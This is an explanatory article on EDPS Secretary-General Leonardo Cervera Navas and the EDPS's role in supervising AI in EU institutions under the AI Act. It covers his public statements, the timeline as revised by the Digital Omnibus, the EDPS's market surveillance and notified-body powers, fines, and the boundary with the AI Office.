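# Leonardo Cervera Navas on the European Data Protection Supervisor's role under the AI Act

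## Who Leonardo Cervera Navas is and what he has said

Leonardo Cervera Navas is Secretary-General of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that checks how the European Union's own institutions handle personal data. In 2024 the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, also put the EDPS in charge of supervising the AI systems that those institutions use. Cervera Navas runs the secretariat that has to do much of this work, and he was speaking publicly about AI before the Act became law.

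There are about 80 of these institutions, including the European Commission, the European Parliament, and dozens of specialised offices and agencies. "EU institutions" is a convenient short name for all of them.

### Career and office

Cervera Navas is a lawyer by training, with a degree from Málaga and a master's in European law from Granada. According to his official EDPS biography, he joined the European Commission in 1999 and has worked on data protection in the EU institutions since. He moved to the EDPS as a manager in 2010 and became its Director in 2018. He took his present title in July 2023, according to *Leonardo Cervera-Navas*, a speaker profile from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. He still held the post in early December 2026.

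Cervera Navas has made his career in data protection, whereas the AI Act treats AI systems as products that must be safe before and after they go into use. Neither he nor the EDPS came to AI supervision from product safety. The EDPS acknowledges in *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration*, its March 2026 document better known as the Compass, that it must expand its expertise into that field.

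"European Data Protection Supervisor" (EDPS) is the title of both the authority and its head, Wojciech Wiewiórowski. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appointed him by joint decision in December 2019. The Commission published a vacancy notice for the post in 2024, but the EDPS homepage still named Wiewiórowski as Supervisor on 3 December 2026.

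The Supervisor answers for the EDPS in public. On 7 May 2026 he presented the annual report to Parliament's civil liberties committee, and Eunews (2026) quoted him telling journalists afterwards that the EDPS was now making "a full contribution to the governance of artificial intelligence". The EDPS's public agenda shows that he has also attended the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. As Secretary-General, Cervera Navas heads the secretariat, sits on the Management Board, advises the Supervisor, and coordinates and carries out the institution's strategies, so he knows its plans and has a large part in whether they happen. But an order or a fine under the AI Act would come from the EDPS as an authority, and a blog post by its Secretary-General is not legally binding.

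### The AI Act's risk tiers

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. The European Commission's explanatory page, *AI Act*, describes four levels.

The nine practices that Article 5 bans outright are at the top. They include social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. An EU agency that used software to infer its staff's moods from video calls would be breaking the law, unless the narrow exception for medical and safety uses applied.

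The next category, high-risk systems, is legal but must meet strict requirements, such as those on safety and human oversight. The obvious example in a public administration is software that sorts CVs for a recruitment competition. When the EDPS surveyed the EU institutions in 2025, it found high-risk uses concentrated in recruitment and employment, and in the bodies that deal with security, borders and justice.

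A lighter set of rules requires transparency. For example, a chatbot that answers citizens' questions on an institution's website has to make clear that it is a machine. These rules can apply in addition to the high-risk ones, as they would for a chatbot that screened job applicants. Everything else, such as a spam filter on an agency's mail server, counts as minimal risk.

In *Safe and Ethical AI*, his blog post for Europe Day 2026, Cervera Navas wrote that most AI systems are minimal risk and "thus outside the scope of the regulation". This is nearly right, as the Act sets no specific requirements for such systems, but its Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to every organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever the risk tier. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first substantial amendment to the Act, weakened this duty but did not remove it. Organisations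 previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The same amendment changed the calendar, which matters when reading what Cervera Navas wrote in 2024 or 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation is dated 8 July. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated by its research service in October 2026, gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the regulation's footnotes rule that out. The text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before the high-risk rules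 had been due to start.

Parliament and the Council justified the delay mainly on the grounds that the technical standards that tell developers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first finished standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The EU institutions also get the extra time, although the argument about late authorities hardly applies to them. The Act itself names the EDPS as their authority, so no government had to set one up.

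The dates in the amendment's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, match those in Parliament's timeline. For the EU institutions, the calendar now looks like this:

| Date | What starts to apply | What it means for EU institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Few duties yet |
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions | Any banned use must stop |
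| 2 August 2025 | Rules on governance, notified bodies and most penalties | Includes Article 100, on fines for EU institutions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties | Chatbots must disclose what they are; general enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of output from older generative systems | Matters for in-house generative tools as well as bought ones |
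| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III | Recruitment, biometrics, migration, policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that EU safety law covers (Annex I) | Marginal for most institutions |

The row for December 2027 matters most because it covers the Annex III uses, which are the ones the EDPS's survey found. The amendment delayed the rules for these uses by sixteen months and the Annex I rules by twelve.

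Parts of the Act were not delayed. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the law on 2 August 2026. The EDPS enforces it for AI systems in the EU institutions. Parliament and the Council confirmed this role in the amendment, which gave the Commission's AI Office wider powers over certain systems but left the EU institutions' systems with the EDPS. The grace period on transparency only gave providers of generative systems already on the market four more months to mark their output as artificial. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, points out that the other transparency duties, such as those for chatbots and deepfakes, were not deferred.

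Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system lawfully in use before the cut-off date is also exempt from new obligations as long as its design does not change significantly. In its 2024 wording, the article required providers and users of systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The deadline was the end of 2030 for AI components in the EU's large shared databases on borders, visas and criminal records, if those components were in service before August 2027. EU bodies run some of the most sensitive AI in that group, so these later deadlines could matter more to them than the Act's main ones.

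### The record of statements

Cervera Navas has addressed AI and its supervision in talks, in a paper, in a podcast and on the EDPS blog. His main statements, with one that is mostly about data protection, are these:

- February 2023: a talk at CUNEF, a university in Madrid, while he was still Director and the AI Act was still a proposal.
- October 2023: his Madrid paper, which sets out a case for supervising AI.
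- 22 May 2024: Cervera Navas, in *It's hatched*, announces the EDPS's plan for AI in the EU institutions.
- November 2024: an EDPS podcast on the same plan, under its formal name, the AI Preparedness Strategy.
- 27 January 2025: a post on the first meeting of the AI Act correspondents, the contact people whom the EU institutions appoint voluntarily.
- May 2026: the Europe Day post, which presents the AI Act as one of Europe's "big ideas".
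- June 2026: Cervera Navas, in *Shaping data protection priorities*, reports on a meeting with the institutions' data protection officers on 18 June.

The June 2026 post mentions AI only in reporting other people's remarks. Wiewiórowski commented on the growing impact of AI-generated submissions, and the head of the EDPS's technology unit on forthcoming guidance about AI risks. Cervera Navas adds no view of his own on either.

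The EDPS's agenda lists a speech by Cervera Navas, by video link, to a Spanish university conference in Valladolid, titled "Regulating the AI: the EDPS' perspective". He also sat on panels about the AI Act at the IAPP's European congresses in 2024 and 2025. One panel covered how enforcement would work, and the other covered how responsibility is divided when several parties build and use a high-risk system.

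In an undated interview with PYMNTS, a news site about payments, Cervera Navas recalled the EDPS's opposition to AI that recognises people in public places: "We said no, no, no." PYMNTS called this a victory reflected in the final version of the law, but the interview predates that version. The site gave his title as Director, a title he held until July 2023, while the final Act dates from 2024. He also spoke of the "final outcome" as still to come. That outcome was a partial success at best. The Act bans real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions, which is much less than keeping such systems out of public places altogether.

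All the dated statements in this record predate the Digital Omnibus becoming law, so they contain no reaction from him to the new calendar. The Europe Day post is the latest of them to deal with the AI Act itself. He did not mention the postponement in that post, although it was already before Parliament and the Council.

### Whose words they are

Cervera Navas's statements cannot be treated only as his personal opinions, because the EDPS cites his May 2024 blog post as the source for its own strategy. He wrote the post under his own name and partly in the first person, with phrases such as "in my opinion" and "my view is". Yet the post is the only reference the EDPS gives in the Compass for its statement that it announced its AI Preparedness Strategy in May 2024. It is also the only reference given for the strategy's three pillars: governance, risk management and supervision. On its page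 about the AI Act, the EDPS lists "Our plan for Artificial Intelligence in EU institutions" and the podcast with Cervera Navas among its work under the law.

The post is therefore both a personal and an institutional statement. The three pillars and the steps he announces as EDPS plans are the institution's, which has since adopted them in an official document. The opinions he marks as his own are best attributed to him alone, unless the EDPS has repeated them.

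The EDPS has sometimes used almost the same words as Cervera Navas. In January 2025, he wrote that the AI Act does not "mention or require an AI correspondent" but that each EU institution had voluntarily assigned one. Four months later, the EDPS used nearly the same sentence in its concluding remarks at CPDP, a large annual privacy conference in Brussels (EDPS, 2025), so by then it was the institution's position, whoever drafted it first.

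Cervera Navas calls the EDPS the "AI supervisor" of the EU institutions in the May 2024 post and the "AI Supervisor" in the Europe Day post, but does not use the term in the June 2026 post. The term is easy to grasp, but the Act describes the job differently. Legally the EDPS is both a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already in use, and a notified body, which assesses certain high-risk systems before anyone may use them. Cervera Navas mentions market surveillance authorities once in the Europe Day post, as colleagues with whom the EDPS shares knowledge. He does not explain the notified-body role in either of the first two posts, so a reader relying only on them would not learn that the EDPS may have to approve a system first and check it afterwards.

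## His case for supervising AI in the EU institutions

Cervera Navas made his case for supervising AI in three texts. He set out most of the reasoning in a paper for jurists and economists in Madrid on 4 October 2023. He applied it to the EU institutions in his May 2024 blog post, and returned to the European part of the argument in a text for Europe Day 2026.

### Opportunity and threat

In the Madrid paper *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial representar una amenaza para las instituciones*, Cervera (2023) argued that fear of technology is the wrong starting point. He compared AI to the fire that Prometheus gave humanity, and expected it to improve health care, transport, banking and emergency services. He also argued that personalised medicine and social care cannot succeed without large amounts of personal data. He objected only to bad processing, where an organisation leaves people's data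 exposed or uses it against their interests.

He then rejected the idea that society can have the benefits of AI only by giving up rights such as privacy. He called this an old and false dichotomy, promoted by interested parties, and itself a threat to democracy. He stated this as a principle and did not try to show that protecting rights never slows a project down. The EDPS likewise writes in the Compass that innovation and EU values "are not and must not be considered conflicting principles". But in his Europe Day post Cervera Navas wrote of seeking "the right balance" between efficient AI and fundamental rights, which implies that the two sometimes conflict. The statements are compatible if he meant in 2023 that nobody should have to give up a right altogether, and in 2026 that individual projects still involve compromises.

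Most of the dangers Cervera listed in Madrid were political. Algorithms can infer someone's religion or political opinions from their taste in music or books, and campaigns can use the results to manipulate voters. His example was Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that profiled voters with Facebook data. He also warned of automated accounts that spread disinformation, and of states that watch whole populations, as he said China does with millions of cameras. He described the search for tools to detect fakes as an arms race and called online "cancel culture" a modern form of lynching.

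Cervera Navas wrote that international reports had shown democracy to be in retreat, in Spain and worldwide, because of the improper use of AI. As evidence, he cited a 2021 UN report on privacy and a Stanford study that found that some AI-written political messages were at least as persuasive as human-written ones. These are good reasons to worry about AI, but they do not establish that it has caused a decline in democracy.

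Most of these dangers are also outside the EDPS's remit, as it does not supervise election campaigns, social networks or foreign governments. A CV-sorting tool at an EU agency can treat applicants unfairly, but it will not change the result of an election. His warning about state surveillance is the most relevant to the EU institutions, because some EU bodies use AI for border control and policing. When Cervera Navas discussed the institutions in May 2024, he gave more modest reasons, saying that people may misuse AI tools to exploit the vulnerable and that the tools can be biased if they do not reflect a diverse society.

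### Why rules need a supervisor

By then the EU had adopted the AI Act, so Cervera Navas could treat the need for rules as settled. "Rules, policies and commitments are nothing without accountability," he wrote, and accountability is "vain without supervision". In data protection law, accountability means that an organisation must follow the rules and be able to prove it. He argues that this proof does little good unless someone outside the organisation can demand it.

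He gave no examples in the post, but the EDPS's data protection work offers several. The EU institutions run more than 1,300 websites, and in 2018 the EDPS built a tool they could use to check them for privacy problems. According to the EDPS's *2025 Annual Activity Report* (2026), the institutions have made only limited use of it. Since October 2024 the EDPS has therefore scanned more than 70 of the sites itself every six months and sent the institutions the results.

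A more serious example concerns data protection officers, the staff who check an institution's compliance from the inside. In *Annual Report 2025*, his speech to Parliament's civil liberties committee, Wiewiórowski (2026) reported that the Committee of the Regions and the European Defence Agency had dismissed theirs without the EDPS's prior consent, which the law requires. He also reported that the European Commission had remedied the infringements the EDPS found in its use of Microsoft 365. These cases needed an outside authority to protect the internal check and correct the EU's own executive.

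These cases support his premise, although none of them arose under the AI Act. Supervision also has to be quick enough to be effective. The EDPS received 133 admissible data protection complaints in 2025, 23% more than the year before, and concluded 79. At the end of the year, 180 complaints were still open.

### The GDPR comparison and the delay

Cervera Navas has twice cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, as the precedent for AI. In Madrid, he wrote that Europe could export its solutions for AI as it had with the GDPR, through what scholars call the Brussels effect, in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules because they want access to the EU market or find the rules a convenient model. In May 2024, he wrote that "the world is watching us again as a role model". He also wanted the EU institutions to set an example for European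 countries.

The GDPR entered into force in 2016 and applied in full from May 2018, as planned, but the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules days before the first of them were due to start.

While the delay was still a proposal, the EDPS gave its view jointly with the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities and the EDPS. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026, the two bodies accepted that some of the reasons for delay were "at least partially objective", but they were "sincerely concerned about the potential impact on the protection of fundamental rights". They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency, and to keep any delay as short as possible.

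They also pointed out that a later start brings more systems under the Act's exemption for those already on the market. A recruitment tool that an agency introduced in early 2027 could be exempt, at least for some years, from requirements it would have faced under the old timetable.

The Commission had justified the postponement by citing delays with standards and national authorities, as lawmakers later did. The point about standards is strong, and it applies to the EU institutions too. The EDPS itself regards the standards as critical for putting the legal requirements into practice. Without them, developers and supervisors have no agreed way to test a system.

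To cut administrative work, the Commission also proposed ending the duty to register systems that fall in a high-risk area but that their provider considers harmless. It estimated that this would save at most 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year. The EDPB and EDPS called the savings negligible and warned that providers would have an incentive to claim the exemption without good reason. They supported simplification in general, provided that it did not lower the protection of rights.

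The Commission had proposed that the start date depend on when the standards and other support were ready, up to a final deadline. The EDPB and the EDPS doubted that this would give enough legal certainty. The final law sets fixed dates, which removes that concern, but they are the latest ones the Commission had proposed.

When Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, Wiewiórowski responded that he could not "be happy about the postponement of the deadlines" but recognised that some changes were necessary (Schröter, 2026, *AI, the European Data Protection Supervisor*).

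None of this is evidence of what Cervera Navas thinks about the delay. The EDPS's *Press & Publications* page lists Thomas Zerdick as Acting Secretary-General on 28 January 2026, eight days after the joint opinion. According to the EDPS's activity report, another member of staff held the Secretary-General's financial responsibilities from September 2025 to the end of February 2026.

The GDPR comparison holds in part, because the EU again legislated early and its bans on the most harmful uses already apply. The comparison is weakest for high-risk systems, which matter most in the EU institutions, because the EU cannot yet show how its rules for them work in practice. The amendment does not prevent the institutions from meeting the requirements before December 2027, so they could still set the example that Cervera Navas wants.

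Cervera's own account also suggests that the GDPR is a good model for drafting a law but not for enforcing one. He wrote in Madrid that European solutions need rigorous application and sufficient resources, and that data protection authorities had never had either.

### The "big idea" of Europe Day 2026

For Europe Day, Cervera Navas placed the AI Act in a history that began with the Schuman Declaration of 9 May 1950, in which France proposed to put French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Jean Monnet's idea, he wrote, was to prevent conflict through transparency and shared control, and it grew into the European Union. He described data protection as a later "big idea", which led to the creation of the EDPS in 2004 and the GDPR in 2016, and safe and ethical AI as the latest. He traced the work on AI from the Commission's expert group, which published ethics guidelines in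 2019, through a special committee of Parliament to the AI Act in 2024.

He argued that people underestimate such ideas because they are abstract, but that a shared goal can change institutions. His other examples were the French Revolution's "liberté, egalité et fraternité" and William Beveridge's welfare state.

Data protection and the AI Act are directly linked, because the EDPS supervises both in the EU institutions and, as Cervera Navas wrote, the EU had built on lessons from the GDPR. The link to Schuman's coal and steel plan is looser. That plan moved control of two industries from governments to a common authority, whereas the AI Act leaves AI systems with the companies and public bodies that run them and sets conditions for their use. The comparison explains why he sees the Act as a European achievement, but it is not evidence that the Act will succeed.

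Cervera Navas also wanted to show that Europe is not acting alone, so he named four international bodies. The EDPS is a member of UNESCO's Global Network of AI Supervising Authorities. It is involved in the Council of Europe's work on HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has only been "closely following" discussions at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. In the Compass, the EDPS plans further work with UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the OECD, but does not mention the association.

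In Madrid in 2023, he wrote of threats, manipulation and companies hoping to get rich. His tone for Europe Day in 2026 was very different. He wrote of like-minded countries and a "shared commitment", mentioned harmful systems only when describing what the Act prohibits, and did not ask for money. The occasions explain much of the difference. The Madrid organisers had asked whether AI could threaten democratic institutions, and the Act was still a draft. By 2026 the Act was law, and he was writing for a public holiday as a senior official of the authority that applies it. The change in tone is therefore weak evidence that he now worries less.

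### Who pays, and whether it is enough

In Madrid Cervera compared AI supervision with air safety. Air safety is expensive, he wrote, but airlines treat it as a condition of being in business. He concluded that the companies hoping to profit from AI should share the cost of supervising it, so that citizens do not bear it all through their states. He also wanted independent regulators to have resources that match the seriousness of the threats.

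Cost-sharing fits the EU institutions badly, though it makes sense in a market of private companies. The EDPS points out in the Compass that it oversees bodies that serve the public, not "profit driven market operators". Most of these bodies are funded by the EU budget, as the EDPS is, so a supervision fee would largely move public money from one budget line to another. It could also make the EDPS financially dependent on the bodies it supervises.

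Companies are involved as suppliers, because the institutions mostly buy AI tools rather than build them. The EU could in principle charge suppliers when the EDPS assesses their systems, although they would probably add the charge to their prices. In May 2024 Cervera Navas asked only that outside providers be required to demonstrate that their tools comply with the Act, which would make them pay to prove compliance but not for the EDPS's supervision. He also suggested that institutions budget for managing AI risks, which would fund their own compliance work. He requested "additional resources" for the EDPS without saying who should provide them, and he did not repeat the cost-sharing idea there or in the Europe Day post.

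The EU budget pays for the EDPS's AI supervision. The EDPS created its AI Unit on 1 October 2024 with two staff from elsewhere in the organisation, according to the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026), its yearly verdict on EDPS spending. The 2025 budget added two permanent posts and five contract agents. *AI Act Preparedness at EDPS & EUIs* (Parisini, 2025), a presentation by a policy officer in the unit, also lists seven new posts but counts three redeployed staff, which would give the unit about ten people with every post filled. The whole EDPS had 137 staff at the end of 2024.

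The EDPS had a budget of just under €27 million in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and attributed the rise largely to its new work on AI and cybersecurity. For 2026 it requested 26 more posts and a 27% budget increase. Parliament and the Council, which set the EU budget together, granted a 13.7% increase, five contract agents and 12 posts for officials, five of them for the EDPB. This brings the budget to roughly €31 million, part of which pays for the EDPB's secretariat.

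Assessments differ on whether this is enough. In March 2026 the EDPS wrote in the Compass that supervising "hundreds of AI systems across approximately 80 EUIs" required staff, technical infrastructure and money to match. On 29 April the European Parliament found that resources "remain insufficient", particularly for supervising AI in border control, migration, justice and law enforcement. On 7 May Wiewiórowski told a parliamentary committee that the EDPS was "now fully equipped to guide the EU administration".

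The first two statements deserve more weight because they refer to specific tasks, while Wiewiórowski's came in the closing lines of a speech. The EDPS has an interest in a larger budget, but Parliament, which does not, reached the same conclusion. A rough calculation also supports them. The EDPS's 2025 survey found about 186 AI systems in use or planned, or nearly 19 for each member of a ten-person unit. Not all will need close inspection, but the survey was voluntary and may have missed some.

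More money would not solve everything. The EDPS spent only about 90% of its staff budget in 2025, mainly because it had more vacant posts than expected and the EU had not yet appointed a new Supervisor. AI is also adding work unrelated to the Act. Staff must read and answer every complaint outside the EDPS's remit, and these rose from 555 in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025. The EDPS believes this is partly because AI tools send people to the wrong authority.

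## What the mandate covers and where it stops

Cervera Navas's term "AI supervisor" covers two legal roles, market surveillance authority and notified body, each with its own powers and limits. The EDPS also continues to enforce data protection law, which applies to any AI system that handles personal data.

### The two legal roles

Article 70(9) of the Act makes the EDPS the competent authority for the EU institutions. Paragraph 9 of *Article 74* (2024) also makes it their market surveillance authority, except for the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. The EDPS can therefore check software that the Court uses to recruit staff, but not a tool that helps its judges research a case. Such tools can be high-risk, and Article 74 names no other authority to check them.

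"Market surveillance authority" is a term from product law. *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024), a legal blog post, defines it as the national authority that applies Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. The EDPS is not a national authority, so Article 3(48) adds that references to such authorities mean the EDPS where EU institutions put AI systems into service or use them. An AI system counts as a product here even if an agency built it for its own staff and will never sell it.

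A notified body works at an earlier stage. It is an outside assessor, usually a company approved by a national authority, that tests, inspects and certifies products. The EDPS did not go through that approval because Article 43(1) gives it the role directly.

### Assessment before use

The EDPS's role as notified body covers three uses of AI. Remote biometric identification recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Biometric categorisation sorts people by traits inferred from their bodies, and emotion recognition infers how they feel.

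For the other high-risk uses in Annex III, Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires only that the provider check its own system, which the Act calls internal control. (The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.) An agency can therefore introduce CV-sorting software without the EDPS's approval, although recruitment is one of the areas where the EDPS found the most high-risk uses.

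Providers of biometric systems can also choose internal control, but only if they have fully applied either harmonised standards, which are the official technical standards for meeting the Act's requirements, or common specifications, which are the Commission's substitute for those standards. They need a notified body if neither exists or if they have applied the standards only in part. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, they need a notified body for the restricted part.

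Only the quality management standard was finished by late 2026, so an EDPS assessment would be compulsory if the high-risk rules applied today. Once the other standards are available, providers that follow them in full could avoid the assessment.

A provider that needs a notified body can normally choose any of them. But if the system is for an EU institution, the EDPS must act as the notified body, even when the provider is a private company. It examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management system. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts four years at most, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

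### Orders, complaints and fines

Once a system is in use, the EDPS has much wider powers. The EDPS's Compass lists the main ones, which come from the general law on product checks. The EDPS can demand documents and data, enter premises, inspect without warning, restrict or prohibit a system, and order its withdrawal. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page adds remote monitoring and access to data sets and source code. Under Article 74(13), the EDPS can access a high-risk system's source code only when documents and tests have not settled the matter.

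Anyone with grounds to believe that an EU institution's AI system breaches the Act can complain to the EDPS, which has a complaint form. Complainants do not have to show that the system affected them, so a trade union or campaign group could complain about a recruitment tool. Article 85 requires the EDPS to take complaints into account in its market surveillance, but does not entitle complainants to a decision.

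Article 100 of the EU AI Act caps fines on EU institutions at €1.5 million for prohibited practices and €750,000 for other breaches. The EDPS must consider, among other things, how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether the institution reported it, and the institution's annual budget. The institution has a right to be heard and to see the file, and the EDPS must closely involve any complainants in the proceedings.

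These fines are small compared with the maximum for companies, which for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The money also goes back into the EU budget, and a fine must not affect the institution's effective operation. An agency's managers would probably worry more about an order to switch off a system the agency depends on than about a fine.

Article 100 has applied since August 2025, but the EDPS cannot fine an institution for breaching high-risk rules that have not yet taken effect. Until December 2027, it can fine institutions mainly for prohibited practices and transparency breaches.

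### One system, from assessment to supervision

Suppose that in 2028 an EU agency wants software that searches recorded video from a border area for people on a watchlist. This is remote biometric identification. The Act does not ban it, because the software works on recordings rather than live video, but it is high-risk.

Data protection law applies from the start. Regulation 2018/1725, the EU institutions' counterpart to the GDPR, requires the agency to have a legal basis for processing people's faces and to assess the risks to those people. If the processing is unlawful, the EDPS can forbid it as data protection authority, even if the software works well.

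The provider then prepares its technical documentation. If it has not fully applied the standards, it submits the system to the EDPS, which may ask for more evidence or tests. Without a certificate, the agency cannot lawfully put the system into service.

As a public body, the agency also has to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows organisations to reuse parts of their data protection assessments for this purpose. It mentions assessments under the GDPR and the directive on police data, but not those under Regulation 2018/1725, so read literally, it does not let the EU institutions do the same.

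If the software later matches a traveller to the wrong person, the traveller can complain to the EDPS under both laws. The EDPS can inspect the system, order corrections or stop its use, and fine the agency up to €750,000 if it has breached the high-risk rules. If the agency began using the software for live police searches in public places, outside the Act's exceptions, the maximum fine would be €1.5 million.

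### The bans he described and the bans in the Act

In his May 2024 post, Cervera Navas wrote that the EDPS would develop ways to prohibit and punish "biometric categorisation, facial recognition, the inferring of emotions, and other uses banned". The Act bans only some forms of each of these three uses, though his wording implies that it bans them all outright. As notified body, the EDPS has to assess nearly the same three uses, and it would have nothing to assess if they were all illegal.

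His list is closer to what he had wanted. In Madrid in 2023, Cervera said the law must prohibit remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces and the inference of people's emotions, and he mentioned no exceptions. The table compares his requests with Article 5 of the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024).

| Use | His request in 2023 | What the Act bans | What it still allows |
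|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition and other remote identification | A ban in publicly accessible spaces | Real-time use in public for law enforcement, with exceptions; face databases built by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV | Searches of recorded video; live use for purposes other than law enforcement |
| Inferring emotions | A general ban | Use at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Use elsewhere, for example at borders |
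| Biometric categorisation | None | Inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Sorting by other traits, such as age |

The exceptions for live police use cover searches for missing people and victims of certain crimes, imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks, and suspects in serious crimes. The uses in the last column may still be illegal under data protection law, and most are high-risk.

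Cervera Navas added that the EDPS had recommended the bans during the drafting, although it had asked for more than the Act included. Many of the uses he named are legal, and the EDPS will have to supervise them. He may have meant only the banned forms of each use, and a short blog post cannot list every exception.

### Minimal-risk systems

Cervera Navas also overlooks some of his own institution's powers when he says that minimal-risk systems are outside the Act's scope. According to a recital of the Act, market surveillance authorities may act against any AI system that presents a risk, including those that face no specific requirements. If an agency's translation tool endangered people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the EDPS could investigate and restrict it.

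The EDPS can also question a provider's decision that a system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows a provider to decide this about a system in an Annex III area, such as recruitment, because it does only a minor task. The provider has to document its reasoning, and the EDPS can ask to see it. If the EDPS has good reason to disagree, it can evaluate the system and require the provider to meet the high-risk rules.

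Parliament and the Council also kept the duty to register such systems, which the Commission had wanted to end, but reduced the information required.

### Older systems and shared systems

Transition periods for older high-risk systems create a temporary gap. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union kept the August 2030 deadline for public authorities and clarified that the exemption covers a type and model rather than a single installation. If a company lawfully sold the first copy of a recruitment tool in 2027, an agency could install another copy in 2028 and still have until August 2030 to comply, as long as the design did not change significantly.

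AI components in the EU's large databases, such as the Schengen Information System (police and border alerts) and Eurodac (asylum seekers' fingerprints), have until the end of 2030 to comply, but only if they enter service before 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council kept that cut-off when they moved the start of the high-risk rules to December 2027. A component that enters service between those two dates therefore seems to fall under the general rule, which has an earlier deadline. In the meantime, the bans in Article 5 and data protection law still apply to all these systems.

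A more lasting difficulty is what the EDPS calls "hybrid" systems, which involve both EU institutions and member states. In one arrangement it describes, national authorities supply the data and an EU body runs the system. For example, an EU agency might run fingerprint-matching software for national border guards. The EDPS would supervise the agency, while a national authority would supervise the guards. If a guard detained the wrong person, the cause could be a poor scan, a weak algorithm or a careless reading of the result, and neither authority could necessarily investigate all three alone.

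The EDPS wrote in March 2026 that such cases would require legal clarification. The Act makes cooperation somewhat easier, because it requires member states to put a data protection authority, or an authority appointed under the same conditions, in charge of AI in policing, border control and justice. The EDPS already works with many of these authorities through the EDPB. But it still needs to agree with them on who leads an investigation into these systems, which are among the most sensitive in its remit.

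### The boundary with the AI Office

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. If an agency builds a chatbot on a company's model, the EDPS supervises the chatbot but not the model. When the EDPS cannot get the model information it needs to investigate a high-risk system, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

The Digital Omnibus moved this boundary by giving the AI Office exclusive power over many AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. This power covers the provider. It covers an organisation using the system only if that organisation is also the provider or belongs to the same group. If Parliament's staff use a ready-made assistant from such a provider, the AI Office supervises the provider and the EDPS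 supervises Parliament's use of the assistant.

The difficult case would be an institution that developed both a model and a system based on it. Read on its own, the new Article 75(1) appears to make the AI Office responsible for supervising that system. If the Commission were the developer, it would be supervising itself.

Recital 31 of the amendment rules this out by leaving the EDPS to supervise systems that EU institutions provide or use. In their joint opinion on the draft, the EDPB and EDPS had asked lawmakers to put the exclusion in Article 75 itself. Wiewiórowski said in a press release from the EDPB and EDPS (2026) that the AI Office's role must not affect "the independent supervision" of the institutions' own AI. Parliament and the Council nevertheless left the exclusion in the recital.

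Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding, whereas a sentence in Article 75 would have settled the question. The EDPS would still have the better argument in a dispute, because the binding Article 74(9) names it as the institutions' authority and the recital refers to that article.

### One authority with several roles

The EDPS may have to approve an agency's biometric system, police it afterwards and enforce data protection law against that agency. It must also comply with the Act, as Wiewiórowski told members of the European Parliament in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (2026).

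The most obvious danger is that the EDPS would be slow to find fault with a system it had certified, because that could mean admitting its own mistake. An institution might also be less open in an assessment if it expected the EDPS to use the documents against it later.

National notifying authorities designate and monitor ordinary notified bodies, but the EDPS has no obvious outside monitor. The Act's definition of national competent authorities includes notifying authorities, and for the EU institutions' systems it replaces all these authorities with the EDPS. Read literally, this makes the EDPS responsible for monitoring itself.

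The AI Act requires the EDPS to act as both market surveillance authority and notified body. Article 43 gives national market surveillance authorities the same dual role for biometric systems used in policing, immigration and asylum. The overlap is narrow, because most high-risk systems do not need a notified body.

The EDPS has gone furthest in separating AI supervision from data protection. Wiewiórowski said it had created the AI Unit, headed by Sonia Perez Romero, to be "organisationally independent" of its data protection work. The two sides still have to exchange information. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documents about high-risk AI. The EDPS's list of these authorities consists of the European Ombudsman, the authority for European political parties and the EDPS itself, so in some cases its data protection staff would request documents from its AI staff. Wiewiórowski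 said the EDPS was considering changing its rules of procedure to govern such cooperation, including limits on access to confidential information.

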